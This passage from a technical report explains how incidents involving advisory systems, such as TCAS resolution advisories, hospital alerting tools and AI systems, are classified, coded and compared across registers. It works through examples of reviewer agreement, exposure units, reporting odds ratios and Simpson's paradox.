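- **Severity:** how bad was the outcome, and how bad could it easily have been?

Three events from earlier sections show how freely the answers combine:

| Event | Need | Response | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business jet keeps descending towards a Cessna after a "climb" advisory | Needed | Not followed | The crew misjudged where the Cessna was going | No harm, but the aircraft passed at the same level |
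| The jet at Washington gets a traffic advisory and no RA | Needed, and the RA was missing | No manoeuvre to follow | TCAS's altitude limit and a blocked instruction, among others | 67 deaths |
| A clinician dismisses a head-CT flag on a harmless artefact | Not needed | Not followed | The tool misread the scan | None |

A register with a single field for "advice ignored" would put the business jet's crew and the clinician together, although the clinician was right.

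Even the response can be hard to label. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that some resolution advisories (RAs) are corrective and show the pilot a green arc to fly towards, while others are preventive and show only a red arc of vertical speeds to avoid. A crew in level flight that receives a preventive RA against climbing can comply by staying level, so a reviewer who looks for a manoeuvre will wrongly record no response. The expected response time also shortens during an encounter, from the usual 5 seconds for a first RA to 2.5 seconds for a changed one.

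Investigators can also misjudge the cause of an event. A TCAS unit left in traffic-advisory mode gives no RA even if the other aircraft's TCAS does, and an investigator might suspect a fault when the cause was a switch setting. TCAS also withholds its spoken alerts while a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning is active, so the absence of a spoken alert can be correct behaviour.

### ICAO's definitions

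ICAO's manual on collision avoidance contains standard definitions for these events, and EVAIR, the European voluntary reporting scheme, takes three labels from it:

- **Useful RA:** the system worked to its specification, and there was or might have been a risk of collision.
- **Unnecessary RA:** the system worked to its specification, and there was not or would not have been a risk of collision.
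- **Unclassifiable RA:** the data are insufficient to decide.

These labels classify RAs only by need. An RA caused by a fault fits neither of the first two labels, and a missed alert fits none of them because there is no RA to classify.

The words "might have been" leave a lot to reviewers' judgment. Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international standard for the equipment, has a stricter numerical test for nuisance RAs. An RA is a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the aircraft would at some moment have been less than 750 feet apart vertically and less than 2 nautical miles apart horizontally (1.2 nautical miles at altitudes below about 10,000 feet).

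The choice of test can change the results considerably. Roughly half of the US RAs were between level aircraft about 500 feet apart. These count as nuisances under a test of collision risk, but not under the numerical test if the aircraft were also close horizontally.

Reviewers should also record which edition of the manual they used. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System ACAS Manual Second Edition Amendment No. 1* (2017) replaced most of the chapter that contains examples of problem encounters but none of the appendices, and a third edition followed in 2021.

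### The A320 and the Gulfstream

In one example from ICAO's manual, an Airbus A320 was climbing at 4,300 feet per minute while a Gulfstream business jet descended towards the adjacent level. TCAS issued an RA, but both aircraft then levelled off where they were supposed to, so the RA counts as unnecessary.

The margin was small, however. If the two levels were 1,000 feet apart, as is usual, the A320 could have covered the distance between them in 14 seconds. Suppose its autopilot had failed to level off, and the pilot had started to correct this 5 seconds after the aircraft passed its assigned level, with the standard 0.25 g:

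height gained before the pilot reacts: 4,300 ÷ 60 × 5 ≈ 358 feet

height gained while levelling off: ≈ 319 feet

The A320 would have stopped 677 feet too high, about 320 feet below the Gulfstream. If the pilot had taken 10 seconds to react, the A320 would have climbed through the Gulfstream's level. The RA would have protected both aircraft against such a mistake, and TCAS could not have predicted that neither crew would make one.

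The label for the crew's response would depend on the software version. The example involved an "Adjust vertical speed" RA, which version 7.1 replaced with "Level off". A crew that only slowed its climb would have followed the old advice but not the new.

### Judging by outcome or by what was known

Suppose 1,000 encounters are identical to this one until both aircraft should level off, and in two of them one aircraft fails to do so. A reviewer who judges by outcome will call 998 of the RAs unnecessary and 2 useful. But nothing distinguished the encounters when TCAS issued the RAs, so a reviewer who judges by what was known then has to give all 1,000 the same label.

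Outcome labels are good for measuring the burden on crews. If 998 of 1,000 RAs turn out not to matter, pilots may come to trust them less, even if each one was sensible. But outcome labels are a poor measure of the TCAS logic because they also depend on what pilots do. If better training cut the number of aircraft that failed to level off from two to one, the share of useful RAs would halve without any change to TCAS.

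A reviewer who judges alerts by what was known at the time can excuse almost anything. If the system's rules define what was reasonable, an alert that meets them can never count as unnecessary. The reviewer needs an independent standard, such as whether an experienced controller with the same information would have wanted the crew to be warned.

The classification also depends on whose information is used to judge the event. TCAS had data on the heights and vertical speeds. The controller and the crews also knew the assigned levels, so the encounter probably looked routine to them. Giving TCAS the assigned levels would remove many of these RAs, but would also weaken the protection against an aircraft that fails to level off.

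The most practical solution is to record both judgements. In a hospital, one clinician could read the patient's record up to the time of the alert and decide whether the alert was reasonable, and another could read the whole record and decide whether the patient was really in danger. Many reasonable alerts for patients who were never in danger suggest that the model lacks information that would distinguish them from patients who were. An alert that had no good basis but turned out to be right was lucky and is not evidence that the model works.

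### How the UK Airprox Board codes warnings

In Britain, a pilot or controller can report an Airprox, an encounter in which they believe the distance between aircraft may have compromised safety. A board of experts then reviews it. The UK Airprox Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 18th June 2025* (2025) gives the results for 22 events:

| Grade | Meaning | Events |
|---|---|---|
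| A | Risk of collision | 2 |
| B | Safety not assured | 8 |
| C | No risk of collision | 10 |
| D | Risk not determined | 0 |
| E | Reportable, but normal safety standards applied | 2 |

Separately from the grade, the Board lists between 4 and 11 contributory factors for each event, averaging about 7. Every factor has a heading from the European reporting system, and most also have a more specific British description. Nearly all have a type, such as "human factors" or "technical". Keeping the grade separate from the factors is a strength, because a minor event can reveal a serious weakness.

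The codes for warnings are less clear. Seven of the 22 events have the factor "Response to Warning System", which the Board classes under human factors. The European definition is an incorrect response by the crew. The British description is much wider. It covers a warning that the pilot misinterpreted, one that the pilot did not act on in the best way, and one that the Board expected but nobody reported. The last of these may have nothing to do with the pilot's response.

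The other codes suggest which it was. In three of the seven events, the Board also recorded a genuine warning from an airborne system other than TCAS. In the other four it recorded no airborne warning, so an absent alert is the more likely explanation. Those four include both grade A events, the most dangerous encounters on the sheet, so reading the code as "pilots who responded badly" would probably misclassify them.

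Nine events have the heading "ACAS/TCAS System Failure", but the British description is more specific than the European one. In all nine it is "Incompatible CWS equipment", meaning that the aircraft carried collision warning systems that could not detect each other. One event involved a Falcon 20 jet and a paramotor, and another a training aircraft and a small drone. An analyst who searched by heading alone would mistake these nine incompatibilities for TCAS failures.

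The same difficulty affects alerts on the ground. In two events the Board found that the controller's conflict alert system "did not function or was not utilised". That wording does not separate a fault, which an engineer needs to fix, from an alert that nobody uses, which may call for better training or fewer false alarms.

The Board can record that a pilot took unnecessary action, and did so for two events, both of which also involved a genuine warning. It graded one of them E. But the sheet has no code for whether the warning was necessary, so readers cannot tell from it whether the pilot overreacted to a necessary warning or reasonably followed an unnecessary one.

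Only one of the 22 events involved an airliner, an A321 that came too close to a Gulfstream G280 in controlled airspace. The controller's alert went off but, as at Washington, it was only one part of the event. The Board listed nine factors, including late detection by the controller and a radio call blocked by other transmissions. Most of the other events involved light aircraft in uncontrolled airspace, so their proportions do not apply to airlines.

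### Severity scores in European air traffic control

Europe's air traffic organisations grade severity with a points system called the Risk Analysis Tool. For each criterion, the reviewer chooses from a few options, each with a fixed score, and the total determines the severity. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision No 2011/017/R* (2011) describes the tool and lists five classes: serious incident, major incident, significant incident, no safety effect, and not determined. The tool applies at least to losses of separation, runway incursions and technical events specific to air traffic management.

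Fixed scores make it harder for a reviewer to grade by instinct, but a total can hide what happened. With invented scores, two very different events can come out the same:

| Criterion | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How close the aircraft came | 10 | 3 |
| How late the controller noticed | 0 | 0 |
| How the crew responded to the RA | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

In event 1, everyone responded well, but the aircraft still came very close to each other. In event 2, the crew flew against the RA, but the aircraft stayed further apart. A safety department that kept only the total score could not tell which event showed a need for better training, so it should store the score for each criterion.

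The class "not determined" covers events with missing or conflicting evidence. Without it, a reviewer who lacked data might choose "no safety effect", and badly documented events would look safe. EUROCONTROL's manual for the tool also describes reliability factors, which show how much of the necessary information the reviewer had.

The indicator in the 2011 rules was a yes-or-no answer to whether an organisation applied the classification method. The rules set no target for severity, which was a sensible start because an organisation with a target for few serious incidents has a reason to grade them leniently.

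Since 2023, European authorities have also had to apply a common risk classification scheme to the occurrences reported to them. It considers the worst likely accident and how much protection against it remained, which comes closer to measuring how bad the event could have been. The A320 and the Gulfstream lost no separation, but if the RA was the last protection against a failure to level off, the potential severity was high.

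### Codes for medical devices and AI incidents

Medical regulators share a set of codes drawn up by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, and the FDA uses them in MAUDE. Separate lists cover the problem with the device, the findings and conclusions of the investigation, and the effect on the patient. The device list includes false alarms, delayed alarms and incorrect results, so a manufacturer can record the main ways advice goes wrong, although blank fields are common in MAUDE.

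The person's decision fits the list less well. The category for problems in the use of a device mainly covers people who did not operate it as the manufacturer recommends. A clinician who reads a flag, disagrees and dismisses it has used an advisory tool as intended. If the flag was correct and the patient dies, neither "device problem" nor "use problem" describes the event well.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents and hazards for AI in general. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but aviation usually counts it as an incident, so the number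 of incidents in the two fields can't be compared directly.

An event in which a clinician dismisses a correct flag is harder to classify than one in which the clinician accepts a wrong result, because the patient may be no worse off than without the tool. The same difficulty arises under the EU AI Act.

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It has to suit every kind of AI, from chatbots to industrial robots, so it describes the system and the harm in general terms. A reporter would have to explain in the narrative whether someone followed the advice, and why.

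| Scheme | Correct advice that a person ignored | Wrong advice that a person accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's definitions | "Useful", with nothing on the response | "Unnecessary" if the system met its specification, with nothing on the response |
| UK Airprox Board | "Response to Warning System", together with misread and absent warnings | No exact code; "Unnecessary Action" is closest |
| European severity classes | May raise the total, but the class does not show why | May raise the total, but the class does not show why |
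| Medical device codes | Fits poorly, because the user may overrule the advice | An incorrect result and the harm to the patient |
| OECD definitions | An incident only if the system's use contributed to harm | An incident if harm followed, otherwise possibly a hazard |

None of these schemes has a separate place for all four judgements. A hospital could keep the codes its regulator requires and add fields for whether the advice was reasonable at the time, whether the danger proved real, what the user did, and why. The last two fields should include the option "did not see it", because a user who never noticed an alert neither accepted nor ignored it.

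### Do reviewers agree?

A classification is of limited use if two reviewers give the same event different labels. Suppose two reviewers independently classify 100 alerts:

| | Reviewer B: unnecessary | Reviewer B: useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unnecessary | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Reviewer A: useful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 alerts, so their raw agreement is 80%. Much of this could be chance, because both call most alerts unnecessary. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would both have said "unnecessary" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of alerts and "useful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they did better than that:

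κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers' agreement was little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Both reviewers called 20% of the alerts useful, but each rejected half of the alerts that the other called useful. A manager who saw only the totals would miss this disagreement. The share of useful alerts is 10% if the hospital requires both reviewers to call an alert useful, and 30% if one reviewer is enough.

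Kappa depends on how common each type of alert is. If the same two people agreed on 40 unnecessary and 40 useful alerts and again disagreed on the other 20, 10 in each direction, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. A lower kappa at one hospital may therefore mean only that useful alerts are rarer there. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 alerts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. A hospital should publish the whole table so that readers can see where the disagreement lies.

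Reviewers are also less likely to agree on an event's full classification as the number of judgements grows. If they agree on each of the four questions 80% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all four for only 41% of events. The figure is probably higher in practice, because a confusing event tends to be hard to classify on several questions at once.

The Airprox sheet gives one agreed result for each event, so nobody can use it to calculate how much the Board's members differed beforehand. Written rules can also give different results, even when no human judgement is involved. EUROCONTROL applied two compliance rules to the same crews, and 38% passed under one and 55% under the other, so the results must have differed for at least about 17% of crews.

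Reviewers should record their labels before they discuss a case. Otherwise they may agree because they defer to a senior colleague, even if the definitions are unclear. They should then look for a pattern in the cases they disagree on. If most of the 20 disputed alerts resembled the A320's, one reviewer may have judged by outcome and the other by what was known at the time. A clearer definition would resolve that difference, which a third reviewer's deciding vote would leave in place.

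### Classification by language models

A large airline or hospital may have more reports than its staff can classify, and a language model could read all of them. High agreement with human reviewers does not by itself justify relying on the model. In the example, a program that labelled every alert "unnecessary" would agree with either reviewer 80% of the time, as often as the reviewers agree with each other. It would also miss every useful alert, and its kappa would be 0.

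A fair test would use reports that at least two people had classified independently, and would report results separately for each of the four judgements. Severity may be easier to classify than cause, because a report often states how close the aircraft came but not why. The model should have a "not stated" option, because otherwise it may fill in a response that the reporter never described. Running the model several times on the same report shows whether its classifications are stable, but the runs can all contain the same mistake, so they do not replace independent reviewers.

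A program can remove the end of a report before the model classifies the alert, then restore it for the judgement on severity. This is an advantage over human reviewers, who cannot forget an outcome once they have read it. Someone still has to check that the remaining text does not reveal the outcome, since people often write "the fatal event" in the first line.

For now, a cautious organisation could use a model to choose which reports people should read first. Suppose the model selects 500 of 10,000 reports as possibly serious, and staff read all of those and a random 300 of the other 9,500. If they find no serious event among the 300, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious events in the unselected reports is about 1%, so as many as 95 could remain unread. Staff would need to read about 3,000 of the unselected reports, and still find none, to bring that number below 10.

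## Why incident rates of different systems are hard to compare

Once an organisation has classified its events, it can count the incidents, divide by exposure and compare the result with another system's. But the rate in a register is not the rate at which incidents happen:

recorded rate = true rate × share detected × share reported × share classed as incidents

Suppose system X has 5 incidents per 10,000 hours. Its users notice all of them and report 80%, and reviewers accept every report. System Y has 8 per 10,000 hours, but its users notice only 80% and report half of those:

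X: 5 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 4.0

Y: 8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.2

Y has 60% more incidents than X but looks safer because a smaller share of them is captured. The capture rate, which is the product of the last three terms, is 80% for X and 40% for Y. Because Y has 1.6 times as many incidents, it looks safer whenever X's capture rate is more than 1.6 times Y's.

The formula does not account for false and duplicate entries, which can make the recorded rate higher than the true one. In EUROCONTROL's radar data for 2012, for example, about 83% of the downlink events contained only erroneous messages.

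An organisation that knows its capture rate can divide its recorded incident rate by it to get the true rate. In the earlier hospital example, an audit found 40 cases that met the definition of an incident, and staff had reported 10 of them. This suggests multiplying the recorded rate by four, but with only 40 cases, the 95% interval for the share reported runs from 13% to 41%, so the multiplier could be anything from 2.4 to 7.9. An audit of 400 cases that found the same share would narrow the range to between 3.4 and 4.8.

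### Rates based on a few events

Chance alone can separate two systems with the same true rate. In the recordings from 2009, analysts found two cases of the TCAS reversal fault in about 3.4 million flight hours, or 0.59 per million. To see which true rates fit that result, let λ be the number of events expected in those hours. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

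P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The 95% interval for λ runs from 0.242, where the probability of two or more events is 2.5%, to 7.22, where the probability of two or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by 3.4 gives roughly 0.07 to 2.1 events per million hours, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest.

If another system had six such events in the same number of hours, that would be three times as many, but a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time even if the true rates were equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, analysts would need about 25 events from one system and 49 from the other. At 0.59 events per million flight hours, collecting the 25 would take about 42 million flight hours, or three years of all European traffic.

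The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the analysts' search found only half of the real events, the range would rise to between 0.14 and 4.2 per million. The interval is also too narrow if events cluster, as when one aircraft with a faulty transponder sets off ten RAs in a week.

### ACAS reports per flight hour in 33 countries

Brooker's comparison of European countries, mentioned earlier as evidence of under-reporting, starts from an equation much like the one above:

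collision rate = (reported incidents × collisions per incident) ÷ (flight hours × share reported)

The equation is true by definition, but nobody can measure one of its terms, collisions per incident, for a single country because collisions are too rare. The assumption that this ratio is the same everywhere is convenient but unproven. The ratio also makes sense only for incidents of a fixed severity, and Brooker quotes de Jong and van Es, who concluded that a uniform severity classification for Europe "appears unfeasible".

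His figures for 2003 combine air traffic control reports of collision-avoidance events with controlled flight hours. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated as above:

| Country | Flight hours | Reports | Reports per 100,000 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 108,000 | 42 | 38.9 | 28.0–52.6 |
| UK | 1,225,000 | 342 | 27.9 | 25.0–31.0 |
| Germany | 1,181,000 | 177 | 15.0 | 12.9–17.4 |
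| Netherlands | 146,000 | 9 | 6.2 | 2.8–11.7 |
| France | 1,999,000 | 21 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Norway | 271,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01–2.1 |

Norway's rate is based on a single report, but even the upper end of its interval is less than a tenth of the lower end of Belgium's. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but differences in reporting can. Brooker cites a EUROCONTROL review that supports this explanation. It rated incident reporting as mature in 15 countries and low in 6, while another 13 reported irregularly or had not reported since 2001.

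The 18 countries with no reports need separate treatment, since they may have had no events or may not have participated. At the Belgian rate, Spain would have had about 440 reports, so its lack of reports can't mean that there were no events. Moldova, with 5,000 flight hours, would have had about two, and a country with an expected count of two will have none about 14% of the time by chance.

Brooker proposes two counts, both of events that computers can mostly detect. The first is the number of breaches of the minimum separation, found by processing radar data afterwards. It excludes trivial breaches, such as 2.5 nautical miles where the minimum is 3. The second is the number of incidents that controllers did not resolve, so that a resolution advisory (RA) was needed. Dividing the second count by the first shows how well controllers recover from a breach. In a country with 200 breaches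 and 10 unresolved incidents, controllers fail to resolve 5% of breaches. A country with 50 breaches and 5 unresolved incidents has fewer of both, but its controllers fail to resolve 10%.

He also expects unresolved incidents to lead to collisions at a similar rate everywhere, because the outcome then depends on TCAS rather than the country's air traffic control. But Michalski and Drozdowski later found that airline crews followed 59% of RAs under the more lenient rule and business aircraft 40%, so a country with more business flying might have more collisions for the same number of unresolved incidents. Deciding whether an RA was needed also takes a controller's judgement, which brings back part of the problem that automatic counting was meant to remove. Still, both counts would be much better than reports whose rate varies a hundredfold between countries.

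### COCAM and the attempt to harmonise monitoring

In September 2012 the European aviation regulator, EASA, invited bids for a study of this problem. EASA's *COCAM* (2012), short for the comparison and harmonisation of ACAS event monitoring, was to survey how European ground systems collected events and propose ways to harmonise the methods. The contractor surveyed national aviation authorities and air traffic control organisations.

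According to EASA, the project covered two kinds of monitoring. Technical monitoring looks for failed TCAS units and transponders and reports them to the operator and the regulator. Operational monitoring examines whether an RA was relevant and how the crew responded. A country could do one well and neglect the other. The project compared current practice in both with a set of target objectives and identified good practices, limitations and gaps.

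EASA's summary gives no survey figures and does not name the gaps or the proposed actions. It supports only the conclusion that, a decade after the Überlingen collision, the regulator still thought national data needed harmonising before anyone could combine them. The project usefully distinguished between local, national and regional analysis. A control centre can follow its own trend with a private definition, as long as it never changes that definition, but a regional total requires everyone to use the same one.

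The monitoring chapter of ICAO's manual covers harmonising data, along with data sources and methods of analysis. The manual also supplies standard definitions and sample report forms that countries can share.

Shared definitions do not specify how analysts should filter the recordings. Only 6% of RAs were short after Michalski and Drozdowski applied their strict filter, compared with 38% in EVAIR's data. If 38% is the true share, two centres that apply ICAO's definitions to the same traffic but filter it differently could report rates that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

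Equipment can also differ in how it stores an event. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* describes a prototype that monitors resolution advisories (RAs) from the ground and can record, replay and analyse them. The project proposed changing the format that European centres use for safety alerts, which would make events easier to exchange. The report describes the prototype as ready for offline monitoring but recommends a safety and security assessment before it is connected to live air traffic control.

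A 2012 staff paper by the European Commission found that some member states required by law a report of every occurrence, while others had narrower lists. Two states wanted to widen the European list, two wanted to shorten it, and eight complained about unclear instructions and poor data. *The European Aviation Safety Programme* (European Commission, 2022) lists Regulation 376/2014 and a common risk classification among the measures that followed. Figures from before and after those measures are hard to compare even within one country.

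### Changes of definition and software

A definition can decide whether a trend goes up or down. EUROCONTROL's EVAIR bulletin for 2015 to 2019 gives the rate of reports per 10,000 flights with and without reports of GPS failures:

| Year | Without GPS reports | With GPS reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| 2016 | 2.97 | 3.67 |
| 2017 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 2018 | 3.31 | 8.42 |
| 2019 | 2.77 | 6.80 |

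Over the five years, the rate fell by 30% without GPS reports and rose by 69% with them. Both series are correct, but the one without GPS reports is the right one for losses of separation. Comparing one country's rate without GPS reports to another's rate with them would show a difference that came entirely from whether those reports were counted.

Alert thresholds also distort comparisons when the incident being counted is itself an alert. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa gave about 60% fewer RAs than TCAS II in the same traffic. An airline that replaced TCAS II with ACAS Xa would see its RA rate fall sharply, even if its aircraft came as close to others as before. A hospital that raises its alert threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 will record fewer false alerts and probably more missed cases. A fair comparison needs an event that neither system defines, such as two aircraft passing within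 a fixed distance or a patient's unplanned transfer to intensive care.

A software update can make a system safer while increasing the number of alerts. In comments to EASA on TCAS version 7.1, Boeing accepted that the corrected reversal logic would improve safety incrementally, but warned that the new "Level off" instruction could cause unnecessary further advisories for aircraft on safely separated paths. If Boeing was right on both points, version 7.1 would produce more resolution advisories and fewer collisions. The warning was a prediction rather than a measurement, and Boeing made it while arguing against part of the change.

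Counting incidents separately for each version avoids mixing versions but leaves fewer incidents to estimate each rate from. If a hospital model causes 8 recorded incidents a year and the vendor updates it every quarter, each version has about two. With two incidents, the highest plausible rate is thirty times the lowest, as in the example above, so frequent updates can make it impossible to compare versions by incident rate.

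### Which unit of exposure?

A European short-haul airline received one resolution advisory (RA) in about 3,300 flights, while Michalski and Drozdowski's data give one in about 7,200 flight hours. Comparing these rates requires knowing how long the airline's flights lasted. If they averaged two hours, the airline had one RA in about 6,600 flight hours, which is close to the second rate.

The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one airline has 10 RAs in 10,000 flights of one hour, and another has 10 in 5,000 flights of eight hours:

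| | RAs per 10,000 flights | RAs per 10,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short flights | 10 | 10 |
| Long flights | 20 | 2.5 |

The better unit for an incident rate is the one that more closely tracks exposure to the hazard. EUROCONTROL found in an earlier EVAIR bulletin that airlines reported more occurrences during the approach than in any other phase. Every flight has an approach, however long the flight is, so these occurrences are better counted per flight than per hour. Hours are a more sensible unit for occurrences in cruise.

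Medical systems need a different denominator for each kind of error. For a tool that detects haemorrhages on head CT scans, misses should be counted per patient with a haemorrhage and false flags per patient without one. Suppose two hospitals use the same tool with a sensitivity of 80%, but 10% of scans at one show a haemorrhage and 2% at the other. The first will record 20 missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans and the second 4, even though the tool misses 20% of haemorrhages at both.

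Incident rates also depend on what counts as one event. *Findings and Conclusions* from the *Airborne Conflict Safety Forum* (2014) reports about 150 losses of separation per million flights in European airspace. Each involves two aircraft, so adding up individual airlines' records could give a rate of about 300 for the same events.

Databases often limit how incident rates can be calculated. According to a EUROCONTROL EVAIR bulletin, IATA's STEADES can give rates only per flight and by the region where the airline is based. An Asian airline's incident over Germany therefore counts towards Asia in STEADES, while European air traffic control organisations count it towards Europe. The two sources would place such incidents in different regions even if both recorded every event.

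The exposure also has to cover the same users as the incidents. For 2018 to 2022, EUROCONTROL reports just over 11,000 incidents purely related to air traffic management, from airlines that together made just over 34 million flights, or about 3.2 incidents per 10,000 flights. Including a hypothetical 10 million more flights by airlines outside the reporting scheme would lower the rate to 2.5 with no change in safety.

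Flights with TCAS switched off or in the wrong mode should also be excluded from the exposure, because they cannot produce an RA. They made up about 2% of airline flights in the European radar data, so excluding them would raise the RA rate by only about 2%. The correction could be much larger for a small operator with one aircraft whose TCAS is permanently out of service.

### Reports without exposure data

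Some registers lack the usage data needed to calculate an incident rate. MAUDE holds 275 reports on the Dario glucose meter and 2 on the WAVE patient monitor. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a device's relative safety from such numbers without knowing how often people use it. US crash reports on driver assistance have the same gap. The first release listed 273 crashes for Tesla and 90 for Honda, but manufacturers did not have to report the miles driven with the system on.

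Even without mileage figures, a reader can calculate that Tesla's recorded rate was lower than Honda's if its drivers covered more than 3.03 times as many miles with the system in use (273 ÷ 90), and higher if they covered fewer. Someone may be able to estimate that ratio roughly from fleet size and driving habits. The comparison would still cover only recorded crashes, and Tesla probably recorded a larger share of its crashes because it collected crash data automatically.

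Drug regulators often face the same problem and use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports instead of their number. Suppose a register contains 40 reports on one hospital alerting product and 4,000 on all others:

| | Alert did not arrive | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All other products | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in one row by the odds in the other:

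(12 ÷ 28) ÷ (400 ÷ 3,600) = 3.9

The ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 7.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Undelivered alerts are overrepresented among the product's reports, which is a good reason to investigate. The method also cancels out differences in overall reporting. If the manufacturer reported every kind of problem twice as often, the counts of 12 and 28 would both double and the ratio would stay the same.

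A high odds ratio does not show that the product fails more often per patient. Suppose the manufacturer fixes a display fault that had caused 20 of the 28 other reports. The product's row would then contain 12 reports of undelivered alerts and 8 of other problems. The odds ratio would rise to 13.5, even though just as many alerts fail to arrive and the product has improved. A news story about undelivered alerts would also raise the ratio, because it would prompt reports of that problem and not others.

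In MAUDE, manufacturers filed 91% of reports on AI devices as malfunctions, against 77% for other devices, an odds ratio of about 3. This ratio is hard to interpret because AI devices may malfunction more, they may injure fewer people, or staff may seldom connect an injury with software. The choice of comparison group also matters. Two products, a glucose meter and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 63% of the AI reports, so comparing an alerting tool with "other AI devices" would mostly mean comparing it with those two.

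For a product with only two reports, such as WAVE, it is better to read them than to calculate a ratio.

### Quiet hours and busy hours

Two systems can have accurate rates in the same unit and still give a misleading comparison, because one of them works in harder conditions. In this invented case, A is used mostly in quiet hours and B mostly in busy ones:

| | A: incidents | A: rate per 10,000 hours | B: incidents | B: rate per 10,000 hours |
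|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 in 80,000 hours | 1.0 | 1 in 20,000 hours | 0.5 |
| Busy | 20 in 20,000 hours | 10.0 | 64 in 80,000 hours | 8.0 |
| All hours | 28 in 100,000 hours | 2.8 | 65 in 100,000 hours | 6.5 |

System B has a lower incident rate than system A in both settings, but more than twice A's rate overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rates mainly reflect where people used each system.

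Standardisation removes the effect by applying the same mix of conditions to both. With equal weights for quiet and busy hours:

A: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 10.0 = 5.5

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 8.0 = 4.25

B now has the lower rate. This holds for any mix applied to both systems, because B's rate is lower in each setting. With A's mix of 80% quiet hours, for example, the rates are 2.8 for A and 2.0 for B.

However, the data do not prove that B is safer. The standardised difference is 1.25 incidents per 10,000 hours in B's favour, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.7, so the systems could be equally safe or A could be slightly safer. The unadjusted difference of 3.7 in A's favour has an interval from 1.8 to 5.6 and would pass any ordinary significance test. An analyst who checked only for significance would wrongly be confident that A is safer, because the test does not account for the difference in conditions.

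Sometimes the share of quiet hours determines which system has the lower overall incident rate. If B had 4 incidents in its quiet hours instead of 1, its quiet rate would be 2.0, twice A's. B would then be better only where fewer than two thirds of the hours were quiet. A single ranking would be misleading, so a buyer should look at each system's two rates separately and weight them by the mix of hours at their own site.

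Standardisation can correct only for recorded conditions. If B's operators were also less experienced, and the register had no field for experience, their mistakes would count against B. Analysts should also avoid adjusting for anything the system itself changes. For example, a hospital might compare two alerting models separately for patients in intensive care and on ordinary wards. A good alert may be the reason a patient moved to intensive care, so this adjustment would hide part of the model's benefit.

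### Publicity and separate estimates of harm

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, so their counts depend on what journalists cover. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rising monthly counts in the OECD's incident monitor as an example. More media coverage, more use of AI and more harm per use would each raise the counts, and we can't tell from the counts alone which of these caused the rise.

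Their trial of the method, on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm, shows how suddenly such counts can change. A program based on a language model searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for matching entries. It found 2 entries for 2024, representing two cases of harm, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all the increase must come from the other three, which each described many people. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes such a number can therefore look far more dangerous than one that keeps it private.

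Mengesha and colleagues propose to estimate harm and exposure separately and then combine them. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: among people or uses that face a certain risk, how many harmful events occur in a given period? For an alerting model, the question might be "Among patients scored by the model who deteriorate, how many receive no alert per year?" This fixes the definition and the unit of exposure before anyone looks at the counts.

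The analyst then estimates both quantities from the best evidence available, preferably a direct measurement such as a complete crash register. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources and treats recorded incidents as a lower limit on the harm. If partial sources are not available either, experts give a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

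Comparing two periods gives one of four results:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Suppose reports of harm from one kind of hospital alert rise from 40 to 60 in a year, while the number of patients scored doubles from 1 million to 2 million. Reported harm per patient falls by 25%, so the case counts as "mitigating" even though total reports rose. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a simulation of the kind the paper describes would give about a 72% chance of "mitigating" and a 19% chance of "escalating". Most of the remainder is unclassifiable, because the paper treats changes of less than about 5% as no change.

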